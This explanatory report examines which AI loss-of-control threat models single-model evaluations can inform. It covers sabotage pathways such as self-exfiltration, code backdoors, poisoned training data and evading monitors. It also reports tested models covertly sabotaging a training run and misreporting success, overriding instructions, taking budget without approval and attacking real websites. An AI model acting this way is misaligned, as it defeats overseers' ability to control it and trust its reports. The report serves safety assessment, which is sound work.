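# Which Ways of Losing Control of AI Can Tests of a Single Model Inform?

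## What is loss of control, and what do tests of a single model measure?

In AI safety research, loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop AI systems or their effects. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the concern in the early decades of computing, and lawmakers have since taken it up. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which both require developers of advanced models to assess the risk. Most leading developers now test their new models for abilities relevant to loss of control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In these tests, called model-level evaluations, a tester puts one AI model, usually before its release, in an environment the tester has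 built and records what the model does.

How much a risk assessor can learn from such a test depends on how humans would lose control. A tester can look for signs that a model would copy itself to an outside server if given the chance. But if a ministry has let AI systems take over so much of its work that no official understands it any longer, nobody will find that problem by examining one of the models.

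### Where the definitions differ

The EU Code describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compiled by a large international group of experts, set a higher bar, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under the 2026 edition's definition, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

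Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, give an example of why the choice of definition matters. A coding system wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. This can count as loss of control under the Code, because nobody could reliably direct the system, but it does not under the Safety Report, because regaining control was simple.

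The Code's definition also refers to "a model", in the singular. Suppose a government could switch off any one of the thousands of AI systems it depends on, but would cease to function if it switched off all of them. It could still shut down a model, but it may well have lost the ability to stop the effects of the whole collection. Carlucci and colleagues add a condition about time. They say people inside an AI company have lost control if they cannot halt or reverse what AI systems do to its code and infrastructure soon enough to prevent serious harm.

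Stix and colleagues propose grading the outcomes by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

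The three degrees come from a literature review. The researchers went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a dollar estimate of the damage. They plotted these by severity and persistence, and separated deviation from bounded loss of control using a threshold that the US government uses for national-level events, about $1.4 billion of economic damage in today's money. The chart uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so its two axes show only one measurement. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios came to $30 billion, so none of them counts as deviation, the only degree with a real-life example. Requiring a dollar estimate also favours events over trends. The researchers put human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature.

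The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* draws a distinction that is more useful for testing, between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems until oversight is no longer practical, which can happen even if no model misbehaves. The decisions may come too fast or be too opaque for anyone to check, or people may trust the systems and stop checking. Competition encourages this delegation, since a company that delegates more may stay ahead of one that delegates less.

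Researchers have studied the active kind far more. The loss-of-control section in the 2026 edition of the Safety Report covers only this kind, as does *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of test validity. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026), a statement of research priorities, covers both kinds and describes assessing the risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

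### Four threat models

A threat model is a description of how a harm could come about, including who or what acts, by what steps, and under what conditions. A pathway is one specific route to harm within a threat model. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects to the term "threat model" because it suggests an attacker, and some risks from AI have no clear attacker. The objection is fair given the term's history in cybersecurity, but the broader definition used here also covers harms that nobody intends.

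This report considers four threat models. In sudden action by one system, a single AI evades its overseers within hours or days, for example by disabling the monitoring software and copying itself elsewhere before anyone reacts. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Multi-agent dynamics are behaviour that arises when AI agents interact and is absent when each acts alone. For example, agents that set prices for rival shops might settle into collusion. Post-deployment value drift is a change in a model's goals or behaviour after it has passed its tests.

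Sudden action is active loss of control, and gradual disempowerment is mostly passive. The other two can be either. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and lists the sudden kind among the risks on which AI companies base their capability tests. So the companies designed those tests with a particular threat model in mind.

### What an autonomy evaluation measures

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* lists three factors behind active loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Testers use different kinds of evaluation for capabilities and propensity, and they have to build a stand-in for the deployment environment.

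An autonomy evaluation tests what a model can do by itself over long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a widely cited example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tester connects the model to software that lets it use tools and work through a problem in many steps. The model then attempts over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can check whether the model has succeeded at each one. METR runs each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Human reviewers then examine the runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring.

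To find out how hard the tasks are, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the model's probability of success for each length of task. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is one half.

For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can run unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. GPT-5 also did not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the job, since the professionals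 had none of the background that a regular employee would have.

METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks, and the newest models are too capable for it to measure well. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Results were much weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

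A long horizon therefore shows that a model can carry out long, checkable technical work. Escaping human control would require some of this work too, but the horizon does not show whether the model would try to escape.

### What a propensity evaluation measures

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Testers need it because a model's capability is a poor predictor of its behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which put models under pressure in simulated scenarios with dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour.

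*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), for example, presents seven short office-like tasks that a model carries out by typing commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its team has run short of budget. The proper course is to scale the service down, ask for an extension and record the decision. The model could also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt does not mention this shortcut, but the model comes across it in the files and tools. A program then checks the state of the system to see whether the model used the shortcut, so the score does not depend on the model's account of its reasons.

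The researchers gave every task eight variants, changing factors such as the stakes, the monitoring and the clarity of the rules. Ten models ran each combination of task and variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. That total includes two variants in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so comparing individual variants is better. In the baseline, where the rules forbade the shortcut and the proper course was available, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the proper course, the count rose to 37 of 210. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

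The models also differed a great deal. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the proper course was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's account. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The score measures how often this model, with these tools and under these rules, took a shortcut of this kind. It does not establish a motive, and the researchers caution against reading it as an estimate of risk in deployment. Their sandbox had no live users, lasting institutions, long-running memory or coordination among several agents.

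### When a test result informs a threat model

A test result informs a threat model if it should change an assessor's estimate of the danger. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of the result if a pathway is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(result | dangerous) ÷ P(result | not dangerous)

The assessor updates the estimate by multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

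Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning it takes forbidden shortcuts in 5 percent of runs, and a 90 percent chance that it is safe, meaning it never takes them. The assessor runs 21 tests, the number each model got in the baseline of *Instrumental Choices*, and sees no shortcuts. A safe model would always give this result, while a dangerous one would give it with probability 0.95²¹, or about 0.34. Multiplying the odds of danger by this likelihood ratio lowers them from 1:9 to 0.34:9, so the chance of danger drops from 10 percent to 3.6 percent. With 42 clean runs it would drop to 1.3 percent.

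If the danger instead appears only when many copies of the model interact, a test of one copy is certain to come back clean whether or not the pathway is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an assessor who again starts with an estimate of 10 percent will still be at 10 percent after 21 runs or 21,000.

The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the ratio moves back towards 1. Real cases are also rarely as clear-cut as the second one. For example, a high score on an autonomy evaluation makes it somewhat more likely that companies will replace staff with AI. That gives a little evidence about one condition of the gradual disempowerment pathway, but leaves open how institutions would respond.

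### Four questions to put to a threat model

A model-level evaluation tests one model, usually one copy of it, on one date, in surroundings the tester chose. If the danger lies outside any of these limits, the test will give much the same results for a dangerous pathway as for a harmless one. These limits lead to four questions.

1. Does the cause lie in the model? Carlucci and colleagues draw on aviation and the nuclear industry, where accidents can arise from the interaction of parts that all work as intended. Their examples from AI companies include reviewers who come to trust machine-written code too readily and safety policies that loosen one small change at a time. A tester could examine the model thoroughly and find neither.

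2. Does it show in one copy acting alone? Chin describes risks in which nobody can trace the harm back to a single agent. A test of each agent by itself then misses the thing that matters, however good the test is.

3. Does it exist at the time of the test? An evaluation is a snapshot. If later training or long use would give a model a new tendency, the tester has nothing yet to detect.

4. Can the test environment contain what triggers it? The blocked path in *Instrumental Choices* shows how much this can matter. With the baseline alone, the researchers would have seen 4 shortcuts in 210 runs and had no sign of the 37 that appeared once the honest route was closed.

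If the answer to any of the four questions is clearly "no", the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Four "yes" answers do not guarantee a ratio far from 1, because the behaviour may be rare or the runs too few. Sudden action by one system is the strongest candidate for four "yes" answers, but even then the fourth is doubtful. A tester can build a mock power grid and watch what a model does with it, but cannot responsibly give the model control of a real one to see whether it behaves the same way.

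## Which sudden failures can tests of one model inform?

Tests of a single model should be most informative about sudden action by one system. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) divides this threat into eight pathways by which a model could sabotage the organisation that uses it, and explains why the company considers each danger small. Most of the evidence concerns Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic had tried out the format a few months earlier in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed Claude Opus 4. The company used the same eight pathways again in August 2026.

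Each of the eight makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by leading a company to trust a safeguard that does not work, but none is a catastrophe in itself. Some are also slow. Slightly bad research would take months to do harm, while a model might copy itself to an outside server within hours. In all eight, though, the harm starts with something one model does, so a tester at least knows what to examine.

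Anthropic rates each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity).

### The eight pathways

In diffuse underperformance, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, a model does worse work than it could on research meant to make AI safe. It might write buggy code or spend weeks on unpromising ideas. This takes almost no special capability, but the model must be consistently inclined to do it, because a few hours of bad work change little. In its pilot, Anthropic (2025) tested whether Opus 4 could underperform on machine learning research without a weaker model noticing. Mostly, either the sabotage was obvious or the work was good enough to do no harm.

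It is harder to test whether a model underperforms without being asked to, because the tester does not know how well it could have done. Anthropic had an automated auditor examine ten models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly, and it identified the odd behaviour in seven. The three it missed included a model that passively underperformed on research, which looked like ordinary weakness.

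Targeted undermining of safety research takes only a few well-chosen acts, such as tampering with an important experiment to reverse its result, so a model would need only a rare propensity for sabotage. It would also have to recognise which experiments matter and hide the tampering from researchers who already look for errors. The main capability test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and the model must complete the side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18 percent of attempts when the monitor could read its written reasoning. To test propensity, Anthropic gave the model chances to sabotage simulated research projects.

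Two pathways work through later models. In the first, a model plants a backdoor, a hidden security hole, in the company's code for a successor to use. The backdoor has to be easy for the successor to find but hard for people to find, which takes foresight as well as stealth. SHADE-Arena provides evidence about the stealth. To test whether a model would sabotage code, Anthropic staged opportunities to do so in important code changes and saw no sabotage that was both competent and consistently subtle.

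The other is poisoned training data. A model that helps write training examples for its successor could include some that give the successor a harmful goal. It would need to add enough examples to have an effect, but few enough to escape notice. One session cannot produce that many, so the tendency would have to persist across sessions. Anthropic relies mainly on its general alignment assessment for this risk, and describes its understanding of such poisoning as "somewhat immature".

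In self-exfiltration, a model copies its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server and runs there without supervision. It must get past its developer's security and then earn or steal enough money to keep running. Autonomy evaluations are well suited to this pathway because it involves long technical work. Simulated scenarios can show whether the model is inclined to try. Anthropic says that even a successful escape would probably do limited harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects that reasoning for the company's newer and stronger models.

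A persistent rogue internal deployment is similar, except that the model starts an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's own computers and keeps it running for more than a few days. The same kinds of test apply. Anthropic considers its monitoring a weak protection against this, since one successful launch could have serious consequences.

The last two pathways lie outside Anthropic. A Claude model could sabotage research at another AI developer, and what that would require varies as much as it does inside Anthropic. In a government, it could slant the information that reaches officials to steer their decisions. It would need to choose well what to show people across many conversations without making the slant obvious, and to be consistently inclined to do so. For both settings, Anthropic made only "a few very lightweight assessments" of whether the model's propensities change when it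 works for someone other than Anthropic.

### The two arguments that test results feed

Anthropic uses the results to argue both that the model cannot carry out the sabotage and that it shows no tendency to try.

Capability tests support the argument from inability. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. Opus 4 was also bad at hiding things, and could not avoid mentioning its secret task when it was allowed to reason in writing during SHADE-Arena.

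The argument from no tendency draws on Anthropic's alignment assessment, which combines simulated scenarios, records of early use and some study of the model's internal workings. The assessment of Opus 4.6 found that the model sometimes sent emails without permission or made up results when a tool failed. Anthropic attributed this misbehaviour to excessive eagerness to finish tasks, and found no sign of a harmful goal that the model pursued across different situations. It also noted that earlier Claude models had been widely used without signs of such a goal.

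The second argument depends partly on the first, because a test that finds no harmful propensities is reassuring only if the model could not have faked good behaviour. Anthropic therefore also claims that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from its assessment.

METR (2025) externally reviewed the arguments in the pilot, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a separately published, nearly identical version of the sabotage chapter on Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It agreed or mostly agreed with every major claim it rated except the one about hiding goals, where it was "uncertain". Opus 4.6 might recognise when it is being tested, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

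METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. No test before release could have provided that evidence.

### Why long plans are easier to rule out than single acts

According to Anthropic's pilot report, its evidence gives strong reassurance about pathways that need "extended, high-reliability execution and evasion of detection", but less reassurance about harm from a one-off act.

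If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting through any one step of a plan unnoticed, it would complete a 20-step plan about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). A capability test that shows this level of reliability nearly rules out the long plan, but the same model would complete a single act unnoticed four times out of five. Long plans also give people more chances to intervene. Anthropic expects that a handful of clearly detected attempts could lead it to withdraw or modify the model.

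This reassurance can disappear quickly as models improve. At 97 percent reliability per step, the 20-step plan succeeds more than half the time.

Frequency matters similarly for propensity tests. If a model misbehaves in one interaction out of 100, 300 test runs have a 95 percent chance of showing the misbehavior at least once. If it misbehaves in one out of 100,000, the chance is 0.3 percent. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is about 0.05 for the first model and 0.997 for the second, so a clean result provides almost no evidence about whether the second model misbehaves. A company that used the second model a million times could still expect about ten incidents.

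Anthropic's Subversion Strategy evaluation measures whether a model can misbehave rarely enough to go undetected in testing but often enough to do so at least once in actual use. The company could not get Opus 4.6 to make a proper attempt and had no confidence in the results.

A ninth pathway, included in the 2025 pilot but not in the 2026 list, illustrates the problem. A model could try to harm its developer by leaking confidential information, which might take only one act. Anthropic said this was the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the one furthest from a catastrophe.

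Diffuse underperformance requires frequent acts, which should make the propensity easier to find, but each act is so simple that Anthropic can hardly argue that the model is unable to do it. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on the claim that the model has no tendency to underperform. It relies on the same kind of claim for poisoned training data and interference in governments. METR found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning only for these three pathways, although it still mostly agreed that each contributes little risk.

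### How the argument from inability has weakened

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that those tests could no longer help show it was below the company's danger threshold. A model slightly above the level of such a test and one far above it will both get top marks, so their scores barely help tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

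One of these tests measures how much faster a model can make a piece of code run. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new set of supporting tools, more than double its result with the standard tools, which was below the threshold. A finding that a model cannot do something may therefore stop being true once somebody builds better tools for it.

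Anthropic instead based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that better tools could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities and to understand the organisation's priorities. Their estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent. Anthropic used the survey as part of its case that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, and also to argue that the model could not carry out long sabotage plans.

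METR reviewed the automated-research chapter separately and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the survey was poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Even 16 valid answers would be weak evidence. If 17 percent of all staff disagreed with the majority, a random sample of 16 would still have about a 5 percent chance of including no dissenters. A larger sample would reduce that chance, but wouldn't help if most employees misjudged the model in the same way.

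METR said that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found Anthropic's support for its conclusion inadequate.

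Anthropic had noticed part of the problem. It keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities (Anthropic, 2023). In a February 2026 entry, it wrote that ruling out the research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

By August Anthropic had a harder test, which thezvi describes as measuring how many of the company's past technical problems a model can trace to their cause. Anthropic's strongest internal model, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8 percent. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. That gap leaves some room to measure further gains, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than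 in earlier reports, because its most concrete task tests no longer captured gains in capability.

The argument from inability had also become narrower. In 2025 Anthropic could say that its model was unreliable on long tasks of any kind. In August 2026 its main claim was that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do such things secretly. The company acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

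### The summer 2026 case studies

If models are becoming able to carry out more of the pathways, it matters more whether they are inclined to. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful tendencies in 14 models from six developers. They devised simulated deployments in which a failure would matter, had an automated auditor run them, and read the transcripts by hand. They found models covertly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

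The code scenario comes closest to targeted undermining of safety research. The tested model is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans to train another model in a way that may remove that model's ability to report on its own states. According to the project's records, the agent has objected out of concern for the other model's welfare. The project lead has overruled the agent and restricted where it can post, and the training run is about to start.

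In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the run so that the planned training had no effect, and then reported a routine success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked about it directly.

The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, and another model sorted the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and did so covertly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once. The other ten models never intervened covertly in 200 runs combined, though they often intervened openly. Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without authorisation in 13 of its 20 runs but reported it to the team each time. Opus 4.7 did so in only two runs.

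For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this is strong evidence that a plausible situation can trigger covert sabotage. It is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen in real research, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenario to draw out failures, working especially with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. They warn against ranking models by the results, since a different model might have failed in another version of the scenario. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test. Covert sabotage was about as common in those runs as in the rest, but there were too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

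The clean results are also weak evidence. If a model shows no covert sabotage in 20 runs of a scenario, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true sabotage rate still extends to about 16 percent, even in that same scenario.

The fraud scenario shows how much a model's behaviour can vary from run to run. GPT-5.5 acted as assistant to a fictional founder who was closing a company. In one run it helped the founder mislead investors and conceal a payment, but refused to rewrite board minutes. In another it refused to send a misleading notice. In a third it sent the notice, then found more evidence and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The first run is mainly misuse, because the founder wanted the fraud. The third is closer to loss of control, because the model overrode the person it worked for, even if many people would approve of the warning.

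### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. When Anthropic (2026) released Claude Mythos 5 in June, the summary of its safety document rated the risk "low", which the company corrected to "very low" to match the body of the document. In August, the company raised the rating to "low".

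Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. So the change did not come from a test showing that models had become able and inclined to follow one of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz thinks the risk is at least low and leans towards "medium", partly because he expected Anthropic's arguments to be stronger.

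Three incidents in which models hacked real websites matter for the argument from no tendency. They occurred during an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs. The incident that most concerned Anthropic involved Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this evidence even clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

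This weakens the idea that a model without a hidden goal of its own will stop when its actions could hurt people outside the test, though it does not show that Mythos 5 has such a goal. There were three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Many of those runs may have given the model no reason to attack anything real, but a few hundred more tests like them would probably have turned up no incidents.

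### The four questions applied to the eight pathways

The four questions from the first section show where tests of one model are likely to miss something. In the table, "partly" means a test can capture some of what makes the pathway dangerous.

| Pathway | Does the cause lie in the model? | Does it show in one copy? | Does it exist at the time of the test? | Can the test contain the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
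| Diffuse underperformance | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Targeted undermining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Code backdoors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Poisoned training data | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Self-exfiltration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rogue internal deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Interference in other developers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Interference in governments | Partly | Partly | Yes | Barely |

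Of the sudden failures, tests of one model best inform targeted undermining, self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment, because a single copy could do each of them and a tester can watch for the attempt. But the tests may not include the situation that would trigger the behavior. Anthropic assumes that Opus 4.6 may misbehave in rare situations that its testers have not thought of, and the case studies show how specific such a situation can be.

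Diffuse underperformance only partly passes, because its harm builds up over many tasks. A tester who examines one poor piece of work cannot easily tell sabotage from a mistake. Even a pattern of poor work is hard to interpret, since research areas differ in difficulty. The harm also depends on how much work a company leaves to the model. Anthropic estimated in February that selective underperformance would probably not make an experiment take more than four times as long, because people still took part in all the critical work. It expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of its safety research.

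A tester can catch a model inserting a code backdoor or poisoning data, but cannot observe the full effect because the later model does not exist yet. Poisoning also takes many sessions, so a test of one short session would show only a small part of it.

The last two pathways depend on organisations that Anthropic does not control. METR wanted the company to state explicitly that its case assumes no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, as such a developer might have weaker safeguards. The case for governments rests partly on the assumption that they adopt new technology slowly, which no test of a model can check. Anthropic can build realistic tests of its own workplace from its tools and records of internal use. It has limited visibility into how governments use its models, and says this makes it harder to test the models in realistic enough conditions before release.

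## How far do test results carry over to real use?

Developers test models in environments they have built, and a model may behave differently in real use. External validity is how far a test result holds outside the test conditions. When it is low, a model's refusal to copy itself to a mock server is poor evidence of what it would do with a real one.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the quality of the published evidence on active loss of control. They chose 19 influential studies and sorted them by eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for an AI system to escape human control:

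- agency
- autonomous replication
- goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training)
- persuasion
- reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores the model)
- self-preservation
- situational awareness (knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in)
- strategic deception

Some studies bear on several properties, so there were 25 pairings of a study with a property. Three of the researchers graded each pairing on external validity, construct validity (whether the test measures the property it claims to measure) and content validity (whether it covers the whole of that property). They graded each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority grade was used.

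For external validity, 24 of the 25 pairings received a grade of "caution," one received "insufficient," and none received "reasonable." For example, no model in the two studies of autonomous replication kept itself running without help while acquiring money and computers and avoiding detection. One study found signs that models can copy themselves, and the other found that models fall short on the individual steps.

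### What "weakly plausible" means

The review rates loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, and gives six of the eight properties the same rating. It rates situational awareness "weakly implausible" and autonomous replication "speculative", the latter because the two studies of it disagreed.

These labels grade the strength of the evidence, not the probability that a property exists. A property that almost certainly exists could still be "weakly plausible" if researchers had shown it only in artificial experiments. Under the review's rules, one "insufficient" grade makes a study's evidence speculative, and mostly "caution" grades make it weak. Strong evidence needs at least two "reasonable" grades out of three, so a study could count as strong despite doubtful external validity. Only one did, and it found evidence against situational awareness. The weak verdict therefore also reflects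 doubts about what the tests measure and how much they cover.

The grades are fairly uncertain. All three raters agreed on 60 percent of them, and at least two agreed on all but one. But 79 percent of the individual ratings were "caution", so raters would often have agreed by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another measure, designed for such lopsided ratings, is 0.67. The raters could also see AI models' comments on the studies, which may have pushed their judgements in the same direction.

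The researchers checked how much the ratings depended on the rater's strictness. They found that a stricter rater would call most of the properties speculative, while a more generous one would raise agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible". Both would be rating the same experiments and would differ only in how much they allowed for the experiments' weaknesses.

The verdict is also limited to models released up to mid-2025. The best models can now finish far longer tasks by themselves, so a finding that models could not yet replicate themselves may well be out of date. The review leaves out passive loss of control, so the verdict does not apply to gradual disempowerment.

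### Why some tests cannot be realistic

Testers can often improve external validity by testing more models, varying the prompts and building better environments. For the most dangerous properties, though, Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be "structurally unachievable under responsible research practices". A fully realistic test of autonomous replication would let a model break out of its developer's computers, earn money and evade the people trying to shut it down. No responsible researcher would run that test, so the absence of results from it does not show that models lack the ability.

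Waiting for real incidents would not provide the missing evidence. The review recommends monitoring models after release, but warns that people may fail to notice the most severe incidents, trace them to an AI system or recover from them.

A sceptic could object that this argument makes the risk impossible to disprove, since its supporters can always say that the decisive test was too dangerous to run. But if nobody could have run the test, its absence is equally likely whether or not the pathway is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the missing test should neither raise nor lower the assessor's estimate of the risk.

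Testers sometimes get realistic evidence by accident, as when Anthropic's models hacked real websites during an evaluation. Those incidents were informative because the targets were real, but for the same reason, no tester should have set them up on purpose.

### Predicting one simulation from another

If realistic tests are out of reach, perhaps cheap tests can at least predict what happens in more elaborate ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried this with 13 models. They ran 29 short tasks covering 13 aspects of behaviour and ability, from sycophancy to skill at cyberattacks. They grouped the aspects into misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), scored each group from 0 to 1, and multiplied the scores:

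loss-of-control score = M × C × E

The three factors are multiplied because all three are thought to be necessary. A model that wants to do harm and can hide it, but lacks the skill, should get a low score.

The researchers then tested the models on 400 longer simulated cases, with 20 variations of each of 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure if the model carried out the harmful action and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not catch it. In one scenario, where an agent runs short of memory on a shared computer, Gemini 3 Pro shut down other programs to free some up.

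Models with higher overall scores had higher average failure rates, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The scores were less accurate at predicting how a particular model would do in a particular scenario. That correlation was 0.57, which means the scores account for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

This result suggests that short tests detect tendencies that persist in longer tasks, so a tester with little time could use them to decide which models to examine first. The scores also reflected more than general ability, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro.

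With only 13 models, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for the main correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models belong to the Qwen family, so they are not really independent.

The short tasks and the long scenarios are not independent. The researchers built each scenario by combining one aspect from each of the three groups, and predicted its results from the scores for those same three aspects. The correlation therefore shows that two sets of tests built on the same theory agree. If the theory omits something that matters in real use, both sets will omit it.

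Some scenarios also come close to telling the model to misbehave. In one, the agent's instructions include secretly keeping a malware sample's attack code before deleting the sample. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did so, erased the record of its commands and left the copy out of its report. This shows that the model will follow a harmful instruction and conceal what it did, but not that it would come up with the plan on its own.

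A correlation also cannot provide a failure rate for real use. If every model failed a hundred times less often in practice than in the simulation, the correlation would still be 0.84. The scores could help an assessor rank the models, but not decide whether the best of them is safe enough to release. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score only in simulations and that more realistic simulations are needed.

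### When the setting decides the result

A model's behaviour can also depend heavily on the software around it. An AI agent on a long task eventually produces more text than it can take into account at once, so the software replaces the older text with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the summary keeps the goal but drops the rules.

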